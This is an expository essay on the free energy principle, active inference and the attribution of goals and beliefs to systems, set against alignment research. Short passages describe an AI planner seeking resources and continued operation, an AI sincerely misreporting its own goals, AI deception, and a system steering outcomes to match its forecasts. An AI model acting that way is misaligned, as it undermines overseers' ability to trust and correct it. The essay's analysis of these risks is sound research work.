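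Limits on memory can break the connection between optimal behaviour and updating. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory about an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but cannot remember having passed any. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits also fails. If the driver exits with probability p each time, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. After passing the first exit, a driver with updated beliefs would take the next one, but this driver does so only half the time. The policy is the best available to a driver with no memory, but the attributed beliefs do not update by value-laden filtering. All real systems have limited memory, so the result for optimal agents may not hold for them. It does hold for some limited classes of agent, including any class in which an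 agent can switch to another member's behaviour after a given history and still belong to the class.

### Looking inside the system

Writers on the free energy principle have also attributed mental states to non-living systems since their earliest papers. McGregor and colleagues model systems in discrete steps and consider only outward behaviour. They note that the free energy writers mostly use equations for continuous change with random noise, and study the internal states behind a Markov blanket. The deeper difference, in their view, is that those writers tend to look for one privileged set of beliefs, tied to the system's actual or typical surroundings, while McGregor and colleagues consider every set of beliefs that fits the behaviour, including beliefs about a world quite unlike the real one.

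Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had tried an approach between these. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard decision problem in which an agent collects rewards while seeing only indirect signs of the true state. Biehl and Virgo assume full knowledge of a machine's internal dynamics and try to interpret each internal state as a belief about the hidden state of a POMDP. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule prescribes, and the machine's output must always be the best action given its current belief.

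They show that such machines exist using a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m is 0, which on their reading means certainty that the hidden state is 2, the machine outputs action 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. It then receives an input that has probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25, and the machine's update rule also moves m to 0.25, so it outputs action 2. Both actions are the best ones according to Sondik's solution.

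Biehl and Virgo require a system's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. They contrast this with the original literature on the free energy principle, which derives a system's model from the actual dynamics of its environment, so the two cannot differ. A theory for AI needs to allow for false beliefs, since an AI system may mistake a real request for a test. However, Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, while the free energy principle allows approximations. A trained neural network is unlikely to update exactly, so their current test would probably reject most systems people want to apply it to. The project had funding from the Templeton Foundation and the company GoodAI, and Biehl has no known tie to PIBBSS.

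Virgo gave a talk in PIBBSS's speaker series on goals and beliefs in the physical world, billed in its title as extending the "Good Regulator Theorem". Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published that theorem in 1970, and it is usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The result on value-laden filtering is similar, because optimal behaviour is enough to justify attributing a model that keeps itself up to date. But the observer supplies that model, and the regulator may contain nothing that resembles it.

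### Whether an AI "really" has a goal

On this account, everything has a goal, so asking whether an AI system has one is the wrong question. Many goals can also be attributed to the same system at once. In classical decision theory, the utility functions that represent someone's preferences differ only by fairly simple transformations, but McGregor and colleagues point out that the descriptions in their framework can be very different in character. In safety testing, an evaluator who shows that a harmless goal explains a model's behaviour has therefore not ruled out a harmful one that explains it equally well.

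But some of these descriptions are better than others. "It must do exactly what it does or lose all hope", spelled out in full, is as long as a list of everything the robot does and predicts nothing beyond that list. "It wants the prize" is short, and suggests what the robot would do if someone added a third box. Dennett's test was whether the intentional stance is useful for prediction. McGregor and colleagues' framework does not rank descriptions by how useful they are, which they call a crucial gap. They suspect that bounded rationality will help to fill it.

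A system also does not necessarily reason with the beliefs attributed to it. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though each statement implies the other. The framework cannot distinguish these beliefs. If the worry is that an AI is deliberating about how to deceive people, the form in which it holds its beliefs matters, and identifying that form would require evidence about its internal workings.

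### Agents made of agents

McGregor and colleagues consider one agent in one environment. But many systems that people describe as agents, such as animals and companies, have parts that also look like agents. Michael Levin's talk for PIBBSS presented morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape, as a form of intelligent problem-solving. Bennett (2024), who has no known tie to PIBBSS, describes a related idea, the "multiscale competency architecture", in which cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems all adapt, and higher levels delegate control to lower ones. Each cell responds to what it can perceive and cooperates with other cells within that range. Bennett suggests that this delegation helps to explain why living things learn from less data and use less energy than current AI, and that active inference alone does not explain this efficiency.

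Levin holds that experiments should settle how much agency to attribute to a system, by showing which description lets people predict and control it most efficiently. If biologists can get tissue to grow a limb by changing a signal that the cells treat as a target, without directing each cell, then by this standard they are justified in describing the tissue as having a goal. The answer therefore depends on what experimenters know how to do, and a better microscope or a faster computer could change it.

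Kulveit uses a similar test in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude. He counts a group as a "superagent" if treating it as an agent helps to predict it, and argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of superagents and their subagents. He wants such a theory to use the same type of mathematical object at every level, which rules out one where agents vote and the outcome is a contract, because a contract is not an agent. The objects must represent goals and beliefs, and the theory must be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains agency while its employees lose it. Kulveit likes active inference for this purpose because it is an attempt to express everything as beliefs, and because in the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control flow both up and down.

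He hopes for a theory comparable to game theory, which describes warfare, gambling and board games with a common mathematical structure. Researchers could use it to model an AI in training as a collection of parts, one concerned with being helpful and another with avoiding harm, and to study how the whole changes as they interact. They could also use it to define precisely what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. The post describes what such a theory should do but does not supply one.

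A reviewer of Kulveit's post, who was only partly convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, offered a toy model showing that two agents do not automatically form a larger agent. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each can be described as wanting to match the other while believing that the other would avoid any predictable choice, which makes flipping the unique best option. The pair together cannot be described this way. Their joint result is an even mixture of four outcomes, so under any goal, some fixed pair of choices must do at least as well as flipping. The same argument shows that random policies cannot be uniquely optimal.

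Matthew Lutz, a 2023 PIBBSS fellow, had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. According to Nora and Dusan, Lutz ran experiments on what capabilities might emerge in groups of language models that a single, more powerful model would lack.

Richard Ngo, who has no known tie to PIBBSS, took up the same problem in 2025 after leaving OpenAI. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies in the same way to parts and wholes, and is trying to extend active inference to get it. He thinks active inference lacks an account of how parts with conflicting goals should reach a decision. As an invented example, suppose one part of a system has a fixed prior that the room will be at 18 degrees and another that it will be at 22. If both hold their priors equally firmly, the standard way of combining two bell curves gives 20, a sensible compromise. But if the second part triples the precision of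 its prior, the result moves to (18 + 3 × 22)/4 = 21. Parts with their own interests would therefore have reason to overstate their confidence, and the formula does nothing to discourage it. Averaging also fails when the midpoint is worthless, as when one part expects to be at a party and the other at home in bed.

Ngo sees a related problem in the standard theory of expected utility. If Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them. If the weights are equal, it does not care who gets the cake. Critics replied that Alice and Bob could both gain on average by agreeing beforehand to give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but argued that such agreements fail when the bargainers cannot foresee every case or trust each other with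 the power to decide. His alternative, "coalitional agency", would keep some way of respecting each part's interests after the parts merge. It is still a research programme without a finished formalism.

### Systems that treat themselves as agents

In all these cases somebody outside the system chooses how to describe it, whereas the "auto-intentional" systems in Deane and Howdle's fellowship project describe themselves. Nora and Dusan's account of the project does not mention active inference, so it is better to treat the project as related work than as an application of Friston's theory.

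One way to fill in the project's argument about power-seeking is to note that a system making a long plan has to predict its own later actions. It can do this with little computation by attributing a stable goal to itself, just as an outside observer could, and this makes longer plans feasible. Resources and continued operation would help with almost any such goal, so the system has a reason to seek them. Whether AI systems would learn to do this is an empirical question.

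If systems acted on descriptions of themselves, it would matter which of the many possible descriptions they used. An outside theorist can describe a robot as wanting a prize or as wanting to open box A and then box B, and the choice doesn't affect what the robot does. It does affect a robot that acts on its own description. If B turns out to be empty and a third box appears, a robot that believes it wants the prize will open the third box, while one that believes it wanted only to open A and B will stop.

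A self-description can also be wrong. In a separate project, Deane drew on research into "motivated inattention", the habit of turning attention away from unwelcome evidence, and asked whether AI systems could do something similar. In people, this habit may contribute to delusional beliefs in several psychiatric conditions. An AI system that had it could keep a false account of its own goals and report it sincerely.

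## Whether these theories help with alignment

Active inference is useful to alignment researchers only if it helps them learn something about AI systems that they would otherwise have missed. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI and has given a talk for PIBBSS, thinks the free energy principle mostly adds confusion. He listed his objections in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Roman Leventov, who co-wrote *Predictive Minds* with Kulveit and others, answered them point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He judged some of the objections valid but none of them strong.

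Byrnes objects to Friston's principle as a theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates the heartbeat, but he accepts several related claims about the cortex. He agrees that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, has a generative model that predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. For example, someone who sees a ball fall without bouncing will not expect a bounce next time. He also accepts that the cortex interprets its input in a loosely Bayesian way, and that the model includes people's own actions, so someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move. These claims are about one part of the brain, and they could turn out to be false.

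### A principle that no observation can refute

Byrnes starts from Friston's concession that no observation could refute the free energy principle. Anything that follows from the principle also follows from its premises, which are roughly that a thing stays intact and keeps its internal state steady, so a researcher can ignore it. A principle that can't be refuted can still be useful. Noether's theorem, which gives a conservation law for each symmetry in the laws of physics, can't be refuted either, but a physicist who avoided it would more or less have to prove it again to show that a lone molecule keeps its angular momentum. Byrnes has found no claim about how the brain works that depends on the free energy principle in this way.

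He suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by trying to imagine a very simple thing that stays intact without behaving that way. For example, a microbe drifting in a perfectly uniform broth could survive without ever exploring, so the claim that living things must explore needs some further assumption.

Leventov agrees that the principle is a mathematical tool, and notes that its proponents also compare it to Noether's theorem. He thinks it unfair to judge the theory on work from before 2022, when it gained a version that describes whole paths through time and does not need a steady state. But he concedes that the principle concerns only a system's beliefs about the present, while an agent needs beliefs about the future. Active inference adds these, but he finds the way Friston and colleagues get from the principle to active inference unconvincing, and prefers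 to say that the one inspired the other.

If he is right, a claim that some AI model acts to confirm its own predictions needs evidence like any other hypothesis.

### Thermostats and lizards

A thermostat turns on a heater when a metal coil moves past a set point. In active inference terms, the thermostat and heater "predict" a constant temperature and make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the coil were a bit sticky, if two thermostats both had to be on before the heater started, or if the heater could start only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback control system can answer easily. A sticky coil, for instance, lets the room get colder before the heater starts and hotter before it stops. Someone thinking in terms of predictions would probably have to translate the question back into control theory first. Byrnes once designed a complicated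 control system for a job, and says that knowing about active inference would not have helped.

Leventov replied that control theory suits machines that engineers design, but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow and learn. In a later discussion he agreed that describing a real thermostat as an active inference agent would be unhelpful, but said it would not be incorrect, because the description is a more general version of the ordinary one.

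Byrnes made the same argument about a lizard that seeks warmth when cold and shade when hot. He asked readers to suppose that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm. Leventov objected that imposing reinforcement learning on a lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts the lizard's behavior better. Leventov later said he had skipped over Byrnes's supposition. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the example so that the lizard's brain follows a textbook algorithm step by step.

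Leventov also argues that active inference is the more general theory, because one form of reinforcement learning is a special case of it. This is a weak reason to prefer it, since a theory that fits more kinds of agent predicts less about each of them.

Byrnes's advice amounts to describing each part of a system by the algorithm it runs. This is only partly easy for a language model, because engineers know how they trained it but know much less about the procedures the network learned. Leventov's reply is most persuasive here, but it shows only that control theory may fall short, not that active inference would do better.

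### Neurons that play Pong

Byrnes had asked for a claim about the brain that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. Leventov offered the DishBrain experiment. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They reported the experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022).

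Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball to the cells. The choice of electrode gave its position in one direction, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its position in the other. Electrical activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second, while after a miss the cells received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. Active inference predicts that the cells will learn to avoid misses, because misses make their input unpredictable.

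The main comparison covered 399 sessions, 101 with mouse cells, 138 with human cells and 160 with controls. The controls were electrodes without cells, cells that received no information about the game, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15. Only the cultures playing the game improved, and by then their rallies were longer than those of every control group. The human cells started out worse than the electrodes without cells, so part of their improvement was catching up.

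In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied what happened after a miss. Cultures that received random pulses improved during the session. Those that received silence did not improve significantly, but they still did better than cultures for which the ball bounced and play continued. The cultures did not reliably remember anything from one day to the next, and seemed to relearn the game in each session.

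These results do not show that the cells learned because the pulses were unpredictable. The random pulses also had twice the voltage of the burst after a hit, came at a much lower rate and went on for 40 times as long. A better test would keep the voltage, rate and duration of the pulses after a miss the same, but deliver them in a fixed pattern. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the predictable bursts may stabilise connections between neurons while random pulses disrupt them. They offer this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, but it would explain the learning equally well if that account were wrong. One measurement also fits poorly with the simplest version of their theory. The cells' activity was more disordered after silence than after random pulses, yet they learned less from silence. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

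A commenter on Leventov's reply doubted that the cells had learned Pong at all. The average rally seemed to last about one hit, and the paddle seemed to cover almost half the screen. A paddle that covers half the ball's possible positions and never reacts would hit it with probability 1/2 each time, so the expected number of hits before a miss is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The cells therefore played poorly, but poor play does not explain why only the cultures playing the game improved.

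Leventov admitted that he had read the paper's abstract and only skimmed the rest. He argued that researchers had failed to explain even a worm with 302 neurons by simulating each one, so a dish of neurons needs a higher-level theory. But he also said that active inference and a form of reinforcement learning would be indistinguishable in such a culture. If so, the experiment cannot favour either. Byrnes has said that even a solid result would not change his mind, because loose neurons in a dish lack the organisation that makes a brain work.

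Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, later used its recordings to compare the cultures with software. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) gave three deep reinforcement learning algorithms 70 rallies each, because an average culture played about 69 in a 20-minute session. With so little practice, the algorithms did worse than the cultures on several measures. This is evidence that living neurons learn quickly, but none of the algorithms was an active inference model. A more informative test would compare how well an active inference model and a reinforcement learning model each predict what the cells do.

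### From bacteria to people

The free energy principle applies to bacteria as well as to people. Byrnes concludes that it is a poor starting point for explaining human curiosity, creativity or self-reflection, because bacteria have at most a faint equivalent of these. Leventov sees this generality as the principle's main attraction. Nobody knew in 2023 whether the first human-level AI would be a reinforcement learner, a transformer or a swarm of smaller systems, or how its design would change afterwards. To keep working through such changes, an alignment strategy needs concepts that apply to all of these designs, and he knew of only two other physics-based theories that might provide such concepts.

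A general principle can still be informative. Conservation of energy applies to bacteria and people alike, and a doctor can use it to predict that a patient who eats nothing will lose weight, because it rules out the alternative. To make his case, Leventov would need an example in which the free energy principle rules out some behaviour in an AI system whatever its design, and his reply does not contain one. The reply does define a goal as a belief about the future, and being goal-directed as believing that one is an agent with goals. Shared definitions may help researchers avoid misunderstanding each other. However, McGregor and colleagues proved that every system fits some description in terms of goals, so definitions alone will not identify the AI systems that people should worry about.

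### Wanting and expecting

Byrnes argues that the brain needs at least partly separate algorithms for perception and action, even though a single equation can cover both. Learning to predict is a form of supervised learning, in which the correct answer arrives afterwards. If you forecast rain and the sun comes out, you can see what the forecast should have been and correct it. Learning to act is reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to discover good actions by trying them. If you take the left-hand road and get stuck in traffic, you don't find out how the right-hand road would have been.

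Leventov accepts that the two are nearly always separate in practice, but thinks researchers should also study what they do together. He compares them to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Studying either network alone would not explain the result. He adds that perception exists to guide action, so it makes little sense to study it alone. These arguments justify studying the whole system, but researchers can do that without calling goals a kind of belief.

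Byrnes also wants to separate real predictions from things that are only called predictions. A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, while a thermostat does not. Leventov complained that Byrnes had not defined this distinction, although the weather example includes a reasonable definition. In December 2024 Byrnes added a simpler objection, that people can want something or expect it, either without the other. Someone with a lottery ticket, for example, wants to win but expects to lose.

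The mathematics of active inference can represent the lottery ticket example. In the comments, Leventov defined a goal as a probability distribution over future observations, which the agent uses to choose its actions. The ticket holder's goal might give winning a probability of 0.99, while her forecast gives it one in a million. These probabilities are separate in the formulas, but both are called beliefs in active inference. When the commenter asked why the goal should not be a utility function, Leventov replied that real goals are almost never sharp.

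Mixing up forecasts and preferences could do harm in an AI system, because a model's forecasts should be accurate whatever its preferences are. If training used one set of beliefs as both forecasts and goals, the system could reduce the mismatch by forecasting the outcomes it preferred, or by making a bad outcome it had forecast come true. Designers who use active inference therefore have to keep forecasts and preferences separate, which is close to the usual division between a world model and a reward.

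Leventov's main doubt about active inference is that it assumes an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. He thinks most thinking systems cannot, and calls this the problem of intrinsic contextuality. In an invented example, someone answers three yes-or-no questions two at a time and always gives opposite answers to the two. No set of probabilities for all three answers can reproduce this, because at least two of the three answers must match. A model can reproduce it by including which pair the questioner chose, but then the person no longer has one settled belief about each question.

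Leventov thinks that a full theory would need quantum probability, and that active inference in its current form is "doomed" as a general theory of agency, though still useful in the way that Newtonian mechanics is. Researchers may also be wrong to attribute a single set of beliefs to a language model, because it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. This problem does not depend on the quantum mathematics.

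### Which systems meet the conditions

Byrnes treats the principle as true but unhelpful. Miguel Aguilera, who has also given a talk for PIBBSS, raised the separate problem that the principle's conditions may rarely hold. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested those conditions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, using very simple systems in which random noise acts on variables that influence each other weakly and in proportion to their values.

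Friston's argument usually begins with a system whose inside and outside affect each other only through its sensory and active states. It also needs those states to form a Markov blanket, which is a separate, statistical condition. Aguilera and colleagues show that the first condition does not guarantee the second, because influences travel around the loop over time and leave correlations behind. With one variable of each kind, and ignoring still smaller effects, a Markov blanket requires

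(S→O × S→I) + (A→O × A→I) = 0

where S→O is the strength with which the sensory state affects the outside, S→I the strength with which it affects the inside, and the other two terms are the same for the active state. If all four strengths are 0.1, the sum is 0.02 and the blanket fails slightly. It holds if exactly one of them is −0.1 instead, but there is no obvious reason why a living thing's influences should cancel so neatly.

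The argument also excludes certain circulating flows between the parts of the system. In the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, removing these flows forces each part to affect its neighbour as much as its neighbour affects it. Living things usually lack this symmetry; the eye, for example, responds to sunlight but has no effect on the sun.

Even where these conditions hold, the principle describes an average over many histories that lead to the same blanket state, while what a particular system does next depends on its own history. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the statement that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do. In their calculation for very weak influences, the free energy description matched the movement of the most likely state only in a system that had no noise and observed its surroundings without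 affecting them, a very different case from an AI agent that acts on the world.

They expected the problems to be worse in more complex systems but did not prove this. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) replied that their derivations were largely correct but not fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel accepted that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for some simple systems, and conjectured that the path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power.

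### Maps and territories

Mel Andrews, whose tie to PIBBSS is unconfirmed, thinks people on both sides are asking the wrong question. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews 2021) distinguishes a model's structure, such as a set of equations, from its construal, which is what scientists take the equations to represent. The same equations can be used to represent different things, and are not themselves about any of them. Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied when the First World War stopped most fishing.

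For Andrews, the free energy principle is likewise only a structure, with no empirical content until someone decides what its variables stand for. Critics who demand that it be falsifiable are therefore making a category mistake. Supporters are also mistaken when they treat its quantities as things that exist in nature. On this view, predictions about an AI system come from a particular model, and their success or failure doesn't count for or against the principle.

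Some critics say users of the principle confuse the map with the territory. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that this criticism is itself a fallacy when the principle is used carefully. They describe the principle as a theory of "inferences of inferences". For example, a biologist's model of a cell is a map that represents the cell as having its own map of its surroundings. The biologist can say the cell behaves as if it were making inferences without mistaking the model for the cell. Neither Ramstead nor Sakthivadivel has a known tie to PIBBSS.

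This is a good answer to the charge of confusion, and Andrews could accept much of it. But if an evaluator's map portrays an AI model as believing that nobody is watching, the evaluator still needs to know whether this description predicts the model's behaviour better than other descriptions. Ramstead and colleagues defend the use of such maps in general, but they don't answer that question or Aguilera's question of which systems the map fits.

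### What alignment research has gained

PIBBSS assessed its own results after the 2022 fellowship. Conceptual projects made up about half of the portfolio, and roughly half of those gained momentum. PIBBSS described their impact as "mostly indirect" and acknowledged that written output lagged. These figures cover all the conceptual projects, so they do not show whether work on the free energy principle and active inference did better or worse than the rest.

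Von Stengel has defended exploratory research. One general argument for it is that nobody can tell in advance which borrowed idea will prove useful, so a few successes can justify many dead ends. That argument holds only if researchers can recognise a dead end. Active inference makes this harder, because its language can describe almost any result. Researchers who use it should therefore state early what finding would count against their project.

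So far the approach has given alignment researchers some testable predictions about language models, and the related mathematics has shown how little they can infer about goals from behaviour. Neither is a method for making an AI system safer. Da Costa and colleagues came closer to one in a 2024 paper, written outside PIBBSS, which proposes agents that learn a model of the world that includes other agents' models and preferences. They illustrate this with a sketch of a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise the "ill-being" of others.

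An invented example shows how caution could arise in such an agent. Active inference treats preferences as probabilities, so one natural measure of ill-being is how surprising an outcome is under the other person's preferences. Suppose a robot is choosing a meal for a guest. It thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she likes peanuts, in which case her preferences assign a probability of 0.6 to a peanut dish and 0.4 to a plain one. It thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she is allergic, in which case those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. The expected ill-being is about 1.79 for the peanut dish and 0.73 for the plain one, so the robot serves the plain dish, even though the guest would probably prefer peanuts.

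The robot is cautious only because it assigns some probability to an allergy. Otherwise, it would have served the peanuts. It also has to distinguish what people want from what usually happens to them, or it might conclude that someone in constant pain prefers to be in pain. This would make Byrnes's objection about wanting and expecting a practical problem for the robot's designers.

There is no known test from 2025 or 2026 of such a design on a capable AI system. Researchers could start by building two agents on the same language model, one using a rule like Da Costa and colleagues' and the other trained in the ordinary way to avoid harm, and comparing how they treat people whose preferences they must infer.
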